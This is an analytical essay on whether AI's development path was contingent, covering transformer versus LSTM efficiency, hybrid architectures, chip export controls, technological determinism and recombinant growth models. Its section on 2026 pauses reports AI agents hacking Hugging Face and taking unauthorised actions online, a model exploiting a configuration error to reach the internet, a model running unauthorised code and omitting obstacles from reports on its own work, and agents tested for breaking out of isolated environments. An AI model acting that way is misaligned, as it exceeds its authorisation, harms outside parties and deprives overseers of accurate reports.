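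Merity trained each model to predict the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia. Training took about a day per model on a single graphics chip in his flat. The table shows each model's error in bits per character, where lower is better. An attention head is a separate set of attention weights, and most transformers have many.

| Model | Attention heads | Parameters | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
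| Merity's network without attention | 0 | 51 million | 1.330 |
| Best earlier LSTM in his comparison | 0 | 48 million | 1.146 |
| Merity's network, one head | 1 | 52 million | 1.076 |
| Merity's network, a head in every layer | 4 | 54 million | 1.068 |
| Transformer-XL, 12 layers | 160 | 41 million | 1.06 |
| Sparse Transformer, 30 layers | 240 | 95 million | 0.99 |

With one attention head, Merity's recurrent network came close to a transformer of similar size. Adding three more heads improved the results very little and more than doubled the time each pass through the data took. He concludes that the field could have put its engineering effort into faster LSTMs instead, and that it went in one direction whether or not anyone consciously chose it.

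His results are also evidence that attention itself is hard to avoid. Removing the network's only attention head raised the error from 1.076 to 1.330. That comparison exaggerates the effect, because he hadn't tuned the version without attention, and another team's LSTM reached 1.146 without any. But that was still clearly worse than his network with one head. The design in his alternative history therefore differs from ours, but it is still a neural network with attention.

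Merity was also working after transformers had been invented. His network includes a layer closely related to one in the transformer, and he knew from published results what error to aim for. His experiments were very small, and a design's advantages may only become visible at larger scales.

### Would progress have stalled without the transformer?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both written about the risks of advanced AI, debated in 2021 whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. Christiano didn't count the move from LSTMs to transformers as a jump, because he thought the gain was too small. Another participant objected that LSTMs seemed to stop improving beyond about 100 million parameters. The participant argued that without transformers, OpenAI would have spent a great deal on a large recurrent network and been disappointed, and the field would have stayed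 with small models for many years. Yudkowsky said he had held a vaguer version of the same view.

A 2020 comparison by Kaplan's group at OpenAI provided some evidence for this. LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well as transformers did, but did worse on later words because they made less use of the earlier text. However, LSTMs were never strictly limited to 100 million parameters. In 2016, Google researchers trained LSTM language models with over a billion, though most of those parameters were in tables that represented the vocabulary.

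Christiano replied that nobody can observe the alternative history, since it depends on what other researchers would have done. The absence of an excellent recurrent network after 2017 is weak evidence, because the transformer's success removed most of the reason to develop one. However, many capable people had been trying to improve recurrent networks for years before 2017.

Christiano also asked what is missing from the imagined history. Translation researchers were already adding attention to LSTMs by 2015. If we remove only the 2017 paper, the rerun starts with attention in wide use, and someone else has to think of dropping the recurrent part. If we remove attention as well, the rerun must start before 2014 and assume a much less likely series of failures. A stall is far more plausible in the second case.

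Other groups were already moving away from recurrence. In May 2017, a month before *Attention Is All You Need* introduced the transformer, Jonas Gehring and colleagues at Facebook published a translation network that used convolution and attention and could process all the words of a training sentence at once. DeepMind had published a convolutional translator the year before. *Attention Is All You Need* cites both. Several laboratories had noticed that reading one word at a time was a bottleneck, so if history were rerun, at least the move to parallel processing would probably happen again within a few years.

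*You Could've Invented Transformers* sketches a logical route to the transformer. It starts with counts of short word sequences, replaces words with lists of numbers, slides a small network along the text, widens the network's view to the whole passage, and finally uses the words themselves to determine how much each influences the others. The essay calls the last step the trickiest and acknowledges that the real transformer came from a huge amount of trial and error. Two of the intermediate designs date from 2019 and 2021, after the transformer was published in 2017. The essay therefore shows that a gradual path exists, but not that anyone would have followed it without knowing where it led.

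### The transformer's advantage in compute

How much a world without transformers would have lost depends on how much compute they save, which *Attention Is All You Need* leaves unclear. In English-to-German translation, its smaller transformer scored 27.3 on a standard measure of quality, compared with 25.2 for Gehring's network, with about a third of the training compute. In English-to-French, it scored lower, 38.1 against 40.5, but again used much less compute. One participant in the 2021 debate recalculated the saving from the paper's figures in several ways and got results ranging from no saving to more than 300-fold.

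Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, directly measured how much more efficiently transformers use compute than LSTMs. They trained both kinds of model at different sizes on text from the web and compared the compute each needed to reach the same error. If an LSTM uses compute *C* and a transformer does equally well with *C*/*f*, then *f* is the transformer's efficiency gain.

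This gain was not a fixed number. At a fairly high error it was 7.9, but at a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29. The reason is that the two designs had different scaling exponents. Suppose that, after subtracting the error that no network could remove, the LSTM's error is *aC*^(−α) and the transformer's is *bC*^(−β). Setting the errors equal and solving for the gain gives

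*f*(*C*) = (*a*/*b*)^(1/β) · *C*^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, *C* drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with scale. The two measured gains imply that the gain roughly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold.

This is an exception to the earlier finding by Hestness's group that better designs lower the curve without changing its exponent. Most other changes fit that pattern. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several improvements made to transformers since 2017, the exponent hardly changed. Most individual improvements gave less than a twofold saving. On a small network, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs, together gave a 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

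They estimate that moving from the LSTM to the transformer gave a gain of about 77-fold at typical 2017 levels of compute. At 2023 levels, they extrapolate a 352-fold gain for transformers sized according to Kaplan's advice. Following Hoffmann's later advice multiplies that gain by 3.7. All the improvements they consider multiply to 3,360-fold, and the move to the transformer alone accounts for 72 per cent of that on a logarithmic scale. An earlier study by Anson Ho and colleagues estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

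If these figures are right, a field that had kept using plain LSTMs would have fallen further behind ours as training runs used more compute. At the smallest scales, it would have missed only a useful improvement, but by 2023 it would have needed hundreds of times as much compute for the same result. This result is closer to the pessimists' side of the 2021 debate.

However, the larger figures are uncertain. None of the networks had more than 29 million parameters. Training one that size on a typical amount of text takes about 10¹⁷ calculations, whereas the 2023 figure is based on 1.3 × 10²², roughly 100,000 times as many. A small mistake in the LSTM's exponent would greatly change the extrapolation. The researchers found little published advice on scaling LSTMs, and they accept that better settings might reduce the gap. Their transformers benefited from years of other people's tuning, so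 the feedback described above also affects the comparison.

The estimate also used a single-layer LSTM without attention as its baseline, so it combines the effects of adding attention and removing recurrence. Translation researchers had already added attention by 2017, and Merity's results suggest that attention could account for a large part of the gain, at least in small models. A fairer estimate of what the 2017 paper contributed would start from an LSTM with attention and would probably be much lower.

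The size of the gain also depends on which method we compare against. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger transformers that all use "mixture of experts", a technique that activates only part of the network for each word. Only the amount of compute changes across the series. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, but their gain over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of 2.

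A design with a better scaling exponent than the transformer's might do worse in small networks and overtake it only in networks that are expensive to train. Researchers normally test new ideas on small networks, so they could reject such a design without learning that it scales better.

### Recurrent and hybrid rivals since 2024

Some researchers kept working on recurrent designs, partly because attention takes a lot of computation for long texts. A transformer compares every word with all the earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 words and 5 billion for 100,000. A recurrent network does a fixed amount of work for each new word.

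The new designs also avoid the LSTM's main disadvantage in training. They update their running summary by a simple rule like the one given earlier for state-space models, *hₜ* = *aₜhₜ*₋₁ + *bₜ*, where *aₜ* and *bₜ* depend only on the input. Two steps can therefore merge into one step of the same kind:

*h*₂ = *a*₂(*a*₁*h*₀ + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*h*₀ + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂)

A parallel chip can merge neighbouring pairs of steps, then pairs of pairs, and so on, covering about 1,000 words in 10 rounds. An LSTM's gates depend on the previous summary in a more complicated way, so the chip can't merge its steps like this. Eric Martin and Chris Cundy applied the method to recurrent networks in September 2017, three months after the transformer paper. In a slightly different history, recurrent networks that could train in parallel might have arrived before the transformer.

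Linear attention, which drops the softmax and is sometimes mathematically identical to a state-space model, also follows this kind of rule. The main weakness of both is that their summary has a fixed size, so the network can't look back at a detail it has discarded. Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia tested this in 2024 with models of 8 billion parameters trained on the same text. Pure state-space models did as well as the transformer on many tasks but worse on those that required copying from their input, such as finding a number in a long phone book. A hybrid with only a few attention layers beat the transformer on all 12 standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average.

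Later comparisons also favour hybrids, by varying amounts. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* (2025) describes a hybrid with three linear-attention layers for each full-attention layer. In the company's tests, it did better overall than a full-attention model trained in the same way on the same 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In smaller tests, it needed about 14 per cent less compute to get equal results. Its larger advantage was speed, as it could produce text up to six times as fast with very long inputs. In March 2026 the Allen Institute for AI reported that its 7-billion-parameter Olmo Hybrid matched the institute's own transformer on a broad knowledge test after training on about half as much text.

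In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Maximilian Beck and colleagues compared transformers with a modernised, purely recurrent LSTM in sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The LSTM even reached a lower error for the same compute. Some of the team worked for a company that develops this design, so an independent replication would be valuable. The result is still important because the plain LSTM's poor scaling was evidently a weakness of that particular design, not of recurrence in general.

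Companies have moved in different directions. The Chinese company MiniMax released a very large model in January 2025 that used linear attention in seven of every eight layers. That October it went back to full attention, explaining that linear attention had done worse on complicated reasoning at large scale and that the software for it was less mature. The less mature software is a clear case of a switching cost. Alibaba moved toward linear attention, which its Qwen3.5 models of February 2026 use in three quarters of their layers.

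So the transformer's lead hasn't prevented rivals from emerging. But hybrids are the easiest rivals to adopt, because they can use the same chips, training data and software, and much of the same network. Their success is evidence that lock-in to one exact design is fairly weak, but it doesn't show whether a method that shared none of these things could have competed.

### The chips or the design?

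There are two common explanations for why the transformer won. One is that it suited the graphics chips available in 2017, so researchers with different chips would have chosen something else. The other is that any design that could train in parallel would have beaten the LSTM on any chip anyone was likely to build.

The second explanation is right about the chips. Around 2005, heat stopped manufacturers from making a single processor much faster, so they put more processors on each chip instead. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) describes hardware design as a long series of small improvements that made circuits smaller and more parallel. Chips would have become more parallel without video games, though perhaps more slowly. No one designed the early chips for transformers, either. When Google described its first neural network chip in 2017, LSTMs made up 29 per cent of the chip's work in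 the company's data centres, and most of the rest was simple layered networks.

The same paper points out that researchers also influence hardware, and advises them to write algorithms for new kinds of chip before these are widely available. The Transformer Engine came five years after the transformer, so chips specialised for transformers can help explain why the design has stayed dominant, but not how it became dominant.

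Parallel training was probably necessary for success at scale, but it wasn't enough. Gehring's convolutional network also trained in parallel, on the same kind of chip, and lost to the transformer within weeks. The second explanation's claim that any parallel design would have won is therefore too strong.

The efficiency estimates also count against a pure hardware lottery. Gundlach and colleagues measured calculations rather than hours, so the transformers' speed on graphics chips did not affect the estimates. At the lower of their two error levels, an LSTM would match the transformer only if its chip did each calculation 29 times as efficiently as the transformer's chip. Real chips run transformers more efficiently than LSTMs. Even if better tuning and an attention head reduced the gap to a factor of 5, it is hard to think of a likely chip that would make up the difference.

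I think most reruns from 2012 would probably have moved to networks that train in parallel and use attention somewhere, though they might differ in how much attention they use. Three quarters of the layers could easily have been recurrent from the start, in which case researchers might now be discovering the benefits of using attention in every layer.

Researchers could test this with experiments that are well within their means:

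- **An LSTM with attention.** Repeating the scaling experiments with one or two attention heads in the LSTM would separate the value of attention from the value of dropping recurrence. If the exponents became equal, the 2017 design would matter much less than the headline figures suggest.
- **Equal tuning.** Each design would get the same number of trial runs to find good settings, from people with no stake in the result. A gap that shrank as the trials increased would be partly a product of past attention from researchers.
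- **Calculations and hours on several chips.** If the transformer wins in calculations everywhere, the chips were not the main reason for its success. If it wins only in hours, and only on graphics chips, Hooker's explanation is the better one.

Chips already differ between countries, partly because of export controls, so some of the third comparison may happen without anyone planning it. If laboratories with slower memory or fewer connected chips consistently use more recurrent layers than others do, hardware is still influencing the choice of method. But the laboratories all read the same papers, so even a clear difference would probably understate how far separate histories could diverge.

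## Can deliberate choices change which AI gets built?

Lock-in can settle a field on one method without anyone intending it, but governments and companies also try to steer technology by banning it, restricting its parts or holding it back. Barnett and colleagues think such efforts can delay but not stop a technology whose advantages are large enough. They argue that this applies to AI agents that do whole jobs without human help, so nobody can choose a future in which AI only assists workers.

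### The argument about control

Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. People can give up a technology only when substitutes work about as well at nearly the same cost.
2. If a technology offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages that nothing else provides, somebody will build it despite any ban.
3. AI that replaces human workers will offer such advantages in almost every part of the economy.
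4. Somebody will therefore build it, and people can only choose whether that happens sooner or later.

Barnett and colleagues illustrate the advantage of full automation with cleaning. A person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. But the gain from removing the last bit of human supervision may be small. Suppose a room takes a person an hour to clean, or three minutes to supervise if a robot does the work. Cleaning a thousand rooms an hour then takes 50 supervisors, whose wages may be small compared with the cost of the robots. If so, using AI that needs a little supervision instead of AI that needs none would add little cost, and by Barnett and colleagues' own reasoning a ban on fully unsupervised AI could hold. Their argument is stronger in war or research, where a system that could act in seconds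 loses most of its advantage if it has to wait three minutes for approval.

### Nuclear power, weapons, encryption and cloning

Barnett and colleagues say that the United States could nearly abandon nuclear power because it had coal, oil, gas and dams. Consistent with this, Germany closed its last reactors in 2023 and still has electricity, while the US Navy kept its reactors because nothing else lets a submarine stay underwater for months. But whether coal is "nearly as cheap" depends on whether people count the cost of its pollution, so how good a substitute is can be partly a political choice.

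They consider nuclear weapons the better test, since nothing else is as destructive, and point out that many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. But only nine countries have them today, whereas in 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might by the 1970s. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Sweden and South Korea dropped their programmes. Some countries without nuclear weapons could rely on American protection instead. Nobody prevented the weapons from being developed, but treaties, inspections and alliances seem to have greatly limited how many countries built them.

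Encryption suits their argument better. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let investigators read encrypted messages. Barnett and colleagues are slightly wrong in writing that the government prosecuted developers and that its efforts collapsed within five years. The best-known developer, Phil Zimmermann, faced a long investigation but no charges, and most of the export rules lasted until 2000. They are right that the efforts failed, since anyone with a computer could copy the software. But the rules did shape the technology. To comply, companies built deliberately weak keys into browsers and servers, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites into using them.

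Making a bomb takes rare material and large plants that inspectors can look for, whereas encryption software can be copied as easily as any other file. Training a leading AI model is currently more like making a bomb, because it takes huge numbers of advanced chips, but copying a finished model is more like copying encryption software. If methods keep getting more efficient, any given capability will take fewer chips, which will be easier to hide.

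Barnett and colleagues concede that human cloning seems to be a counterexample. They reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone an advantage, and that it has been feasible for only about one generation. It may have been feasible for even less time. In 2018, Chinese researchers reported the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly the sheep, with two live births from 79 implanted embryos. With a success rate that low, the danger to mothers and children may have deterred people as much as any law. Ordinary reproduction is also an obvious substitute for cloning, so cloning is a weak test of whether people can resist a technology with large and unique advantages.

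### Could anything refute the thesis?

No finite record can contradict the claim that somebody will eventually build a given technology. A determinist can say that a technology people gave up had substitutes or too small an advantage, and that one they held back despite its large advantages was only delayed.

The claim becomes testable if we treat it as one about rates. Suppose there is a chance *h* each year that somebody breaks a ban. The chance that it holds for *T* years is then

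P(ban holds) = (1 − *h*)*ᵀ*

Nobody has verifiably cloned a human in the 29 years since the world learned of Dolly. If the yearly chance *h* were 10 per cent, the probability of going 29 years without a clone would be only 5 per cent, but if *h* were 2 per cent, it would be 56 per cent. So the record is evidence against a high yearly chance, but it is too short to distinguish 2 per cent from zero. A yearly chance of 2 per cent implies an average wait of 50 years, and most people would consider a ban that lasted that long a success.

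Barnett and colleagues limit their claim to technologies with quick and overwhelming advantages, so it can be tested. A technology that clearly fit that description and stayed unbuilt for half a century would count against it. But we mostly learn how large a technology's advantages are by building and using it. If people suppressed a very powerful technology early on, we might never know it was a counterexample.

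### Replies to the Mechanize essay

One critic argues that a handful of people and moments decide much of history. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system wrongly reported five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. The critic believes nuclear war would have followed if Petrov had obeyed protocol, although his superiors might have doubted the warning too. Such a war could have prevented modern AI for a very long time. But Barnett and colleagues are discussing what a working economy builds, and Petrov's decision is weak evidence about that. The critic also thinks many such events add up, so that histories increasingly diverge. That would happen only if the events' effects last, and in an urn with weak feedback, even many accidents have no lasting effect.

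The same critic argues more convincingly that institutions can leave a feasible technology unused for decades. California's high-speed railway is far over budget and still unfinished, although Japan has had such trains since 1964. But this is a failure to adopt an existing technology in one country. Similar delays would limit AI's harms or benefits if those depend on widespread use, but would make little difference if one working system anywhere is enough to change the world.

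Keller accepts much more of the determinist view. *Water Above the Ocean* argues that methods of production shape societies, for example because rice needs shared irrigation while wheat suits family farms. But Keller responds to the comparison of history to flowing water by pointing out that some of the world's water is in lakes and glaciers rather than the ocean, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. The Amish similarly still live without much modern technology, whatever the incentives.

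Keller also argues that how an outcome comes about matters even when the outcome is inevitable. In Keller's example, Britain was bound to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and left hundreds of thousands dead. The analogy suggests that people can choose more than the timing of an inevitable change. Technological determinism also gives Keller a reason to worry, because governments that no longer need their citizens' labour may have less reason to treat them well.

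Another critic accepts Mechanize's forecast that automation is inevitable, but argues that who will own the machines and how they will be used is still undecided. The same machines could shorten everyone's working week, or make some people redundant and others rich.

In The Technium, Kelly distinguishes between saying that an invention will inevitably exist and saying that people will inevitably adopt it widely. He calls the first claim trivial, since somebody will sooner or later build almost anything that can be built. The second is much stronger, because the technology must then spread regardless of what individuals choose. Barnett and colleagues' forecast has a gap here, because they move from the first claim to the second when they argue that somebody will create fully autonomous agents and that these will eventually take over virtually all jobs. Even if a company demonstrated an AI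 accountant next year, the law could still require a human signature on every audit for decades.

Kelly thinks people can choose a technology's defaults. Electrification had to happen, in his view, but engineers could have built grids around central power stations or local ones, and governments could have run them for profit or not. But people can choose a technology without choosing its effects. Kelly repeats an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner about Sámi reindeer herders in Finland, who deliberately replaced their dog sleds with snowmobiles but didn't intend the changes this brought to the rest of their way of life.

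### Chinese laboratories and American chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's best chips to China. This created a rough natural experiment, because it limited the hardware available to Chinese researchers but not to American ones. If hardware largely determines methods, the two groups should have started to build different kinds of models.

Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 chip for the Chinese market. It could do most AI calculations as fast as the H100 but exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. The American government banned the H800 too a year later. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base model for R1, and described how in a technical report of December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts transformer, and most of its layers send each token to eight of 256 small networks called experts. If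 those eight were on eight different machines, the token's data would have to travel to all of them. DeepSeek limited each token to at most four machines, which halved the traffic in the worst case. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processors for moving data while the others kept calculating.

DeepSeek adapted the details of its design to the slower connections but kept the same general method. Google had published large mixture-of-experts transformers by 2021, and Meta, which could buy any chip it wanted, adopted the technique for its Llama models in April 2025. Huawei is a harder test because it uses its own Ascend chips. Its Pangu Ultra MoE, described in 2025, is still a transformer that uses eight of 256 experts for each token, much like DeepSeek's. Chinese companies haven't consistently turned to recurrent layers either. MiniMax went back to full attention while Alibaba moved away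 from it, and American researchers have also built models that combine attention with recurrent layers.

The methods therefore stayed close together, which slightly favours Barnett and colleagues. But the experiment was weak. The H800 was nearly the same chip as the H100, Chinese companies had stockpiles and could rent computers abroad, and Huawei's engineers had read DeepSeek's papers. Switching to very different hardware also proved difficult. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's. A laboratory that can still get familiar chips has little reason to look for methods that suit others.

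The controls probably had more effect on timing. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Amodei is not a neutral judge, since he wants the government to keep the controls, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) reports.

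### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026 the leading American companies began to hold back their own models. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then temporarily halted some reinforcement learning, and Anthropic did the same after its own agents took unauthorised actions online (Nolan, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). Anthropic had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed its safety rules (Mills and Sabin, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

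OpenAI paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had teams of its own agents try to break out of their isolated environments, repaired the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The pause lasted 11 days (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, 2026). OpenAI now trains its most capable models without live internet access, and agents that need to practise browsing use an "offline world" of stored web pages (Engadget, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, 2026).

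OpenAI also decided in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that less than two months later the company released GPT-6.2 Astra, which was more capable than the last public version. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) describes a test on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser, in which GPT-6.2 Astra ran unauthorised code in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI tightened the default limits on cybersecurity requests, and admits that this made the new model less useful for legitimate security work.

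The delay therefore changed what customers could do with the model but didn't stop its abilities from growing. It also didn't improve every measure of safety. In early tests, the new model was easier to talk into breaking its rules than GPT-6 Astra was, and it more often left out obstacles when reporting on its own work.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases. An earlier post, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), proposes requiring companies to document a training run's safety before continuing it. But the run would still be reinforcement learning on a large language model.

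### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

In September, Amodei called for slower gains in capability in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), adding that "Progress will still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of those who build and govern it. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January. This latest delay didn't follow an incident. Anthropic used the time to improve security and moved dozens of technical staff to safety work.

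Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses any new leading model to help develop more capable ones. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* (2026) points out that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If research goes *r* times as fast with the new model as with the old one, a wait of *w* days costs

delay = *w*(1 − 1/*r*)

If each new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would delay each model by 7 days, and Amodei's proposal would delay it by 30 to 45 days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they would with no help from AI. That is the effect of all AI help combined, so one new model probably adds less than a doubling, and the present rule probably causes a delay of less than a week. The wait would matter more if AI began to improve itself very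 quickly. However large *r* became, a model could contribute to its successor only after 14 days, which allows at most about 26 generations a year. A 90-day wait would allow about four.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can check when training starts. It grants that there was probably some delay, because the company also disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, including two new models ten days before the listing. But it reports that Anthropic made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei said probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

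These episodes are evidence that companies have some room to wait despite competition, but only weak evidence that they will act against their interests for long. A model that hacks outsiders is a bad product and a legal risk, so OpenAI had commercial reasons to fix it. Anthropic calls its measures experiments rather than permanent commitments. Barnett and colleagues also allow for delays far longer than six weeks.

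### How far choices reach

The evidence so far favors the determinists on whether more capable AI will arrive, because none of the companies has tried to prevent it. Amodei calls stopping its development infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replies for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China. The history of nuclear weapons suggests that such an agreement could limit who builds a technology, but would be unlikely to stop it from ever being built once several rivals are able to build it.

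Choices do affect timing. The companies' delays have lasted from days to about four months, and the chip controls may have held Chinese laboratories back for longer. A delay of a few months can help if people use the time to find and fix flaws, as OpenAI did before it resumed training.

Choices have also changed the form of AI, but mostly in the details. OpenAI's agents practise on stored web pages, and DeepSeek's model sends its data to fewer machines. Neither the pauses nor the chip controls have moved a leading laboratory away from large neural networks with attention. Safety could still influence which methods are chosen, because OpenAI wants to monitor its models by reading their written reasoning. A design that reasoned in internal numbers instead of words might be more efficient but much harder to monitor. If a company rejected such a design while its rivals adopted it, that would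 be far better evidence of deliberate control over methods than any pause has been.

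## Does recombination make the pace of progress predictable?

To estimate how long a pause or an export ban has delayed AI, we need to know how fast AI would have advanced without it. Several economists and physicists have tried to derive the pace of technological progress from the way inventors combine older technologies. If they succeeded, we might be able to predict the pace of progress without predicting particular inventions. But their models imply steady growth, a slowdown or a sudden explosion, depending on what the researchers assume is scarce.

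### The cost of testing ideas

Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, compared research to plant breeding at an agricultural station, where existing plants are crossed to produce better ones. Researchers combine two old ideas and, with enough effort and luck, get a new one, which they can combine with all the others. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* illustrates the model with 100 starting ideas, assuming that 1 per cent of pairs are useful. The table continues the example, rounding down.

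| Round | Ideas | Untested pairs | Useful new ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 1 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 2 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 3 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 4 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 5 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 6 | 17,591 | 152,963,460 | 1,529,634 |

If each test costs $1 million, testing every pair in round 5 would take about 7.5 per cent of America's 2020 GDP. Round 6 would take more than seven times the whole of it. From then on, the number of possible ideas hardly matters, and progress depends on how many tests people can pay for. In a simplified version, each idea brings in an income *y*, people spend a share *s* of it on tests that cost *c* each, and a share *p* of the tests succeed. The number of ideas then grows at the rate

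*g* = *psy* / *c*

If none of these quantities changes, growth is exponential, as it has roughly been for American income per person over the past century. Youn and colleagues' patent data give the idea some support. The share of patents with a new combination stayed level, so new combinations increased with the number of patents and not with the far larger number of possible pairs.

But the model doesn't determine *p* or *c*. In Weitzman's analysis, growth can also stop if ideas get harder to combine, or accelerate without limit if they get easier. His model explains why growth could be steady, but a forecaster would still have to measure the rate and assume that it would last.

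The economist Charles Jones reached steady growth by another route, by letting combinations vary in quality. Suppose quality follows a bell curve centred on zero. A researcher then needs about two tries to beat a quality of 0, about six to beat 1, and more than 3 million to beat 5. However, *N* ingredients form 2*ᴺ* possible recipes, and the best of *K* random recipes has a quality of about √(2 ln *K*) when *K* is large. Putting 2*ᴺ* in place of *K* gives

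best quality ≈ √(2*N* ln 2) ≈ 1.18√*N*

Four times as many ingredients therefore double the best quality, so if the number of ingredients grows by 4 per cent a year, quality grows by about 2 per cent. The number of possible combinations grows explosively, but the best one also becomes harder to improve on, and these two effects cancel out.

This works only if people can sift through the recipes with almost no effort and need substantial resources only to develop the promising ones. Just 266 ingredients can be combined into about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. In a model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl, researchers get worse at sifting as the possibilities multiply, so progress slows but never stops. They expect that AI could help for a while, but any AI would eventually face more combinations than it could search.

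### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything that is one step away from what already exists. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, worked with him to turn this idea into an equation for the number of kinds of goods, *M*:

*Mₜ*₊₁ = *Mₜ* + *P* Σ *αᵢ* C(*Mₜ*, *i*)

C(*Mₜ*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* goods out of *Mₜ*, and the sum runs over combinations of every size, including changes to a single good. The weights *αᵢ* are smaller for larger combinations, and *P* scales the chance of success. With the values Koppl and colleagues chose, 50 goods produce about 0.28 new goods per step and 100 goods produce about 4.4, so doubling the number of goods speeds up invention nearly sixteenfold.

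The result is a long period of almost no growth, followed by an explosion. Koppl and colleagues fitted this curve to world GDP since AD 1. GDP per person hardly grew until about 1800. They conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause, such as British institutions or Protestant culture, and that tinkering would have produced a takeoff somewhere "with probability one". *Explaining Technology* (Koppl, Cazzolla Gatti and colleagues, 2023) repeats the claim that the Industrial Revolution was inevitable and adds comparisons with patent citations and the growing complexity of tools.

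*The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2022) explains why the growth is so fast when inventors can combine any number of objects. Each new object at least doubles the number of possible combinations, because it can take the place of an existing object in any of them. If the first new object takes a year, the next takes at most six months, the one after that at most three months, and so on. The total wait is never more than two years, however many objects people invent. If every combination worked, two objects would become 3, then 7, then 127, and then about 10³⁸.

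The results of Cortês and colleagues also weaken the claim that a takeoff was certain. Koppl and colleagues modelled only the net increase in goods, while Cortês and colleagues let a fraction of objects disappear at each step. In one of their examples, the explosion comes at step 85 with no losses and at step 167 if 0.4 per cent of objects disappear per step. If 1 per cent disappear, it never comes, because the stock of objects dwindles to nothing. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) also mentions work in which the ageing of older components prevents an explosion in some cases. Real societies lose technologies, as the Antikythera mechanism suggests, so whether a takeoff was inevitable depends on rates that nobody has measured.

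### Diamond's objections

In *Entrepreneurs Make Leaps*, a long critique of the theory published in January 2026, the economist Arthur Diamond calls the equation a curve-fitting exercise. Koppl and colleagues set *P* at about 0.0006 without independent evidence for that value, and ruled out combinations of more than four goods. Even a pencil has at least five components: wood, paint, graphite, a brass band and an eraser. Diamond thinks they needed the limit because larger combinations would have made the model explode too soon.

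The published values support his suspicion. If each step were a year, 50 goods would lead to an explosion after about 60 years, not 1,800, so the timing must depend on some further choice, such as the length of a step. Halving *P* roughly doubles the time to the explosion. The model can't predict the date of the explosion when that date moves in proportion to an unmeasured number, although it may still be right about the shape of the curve.

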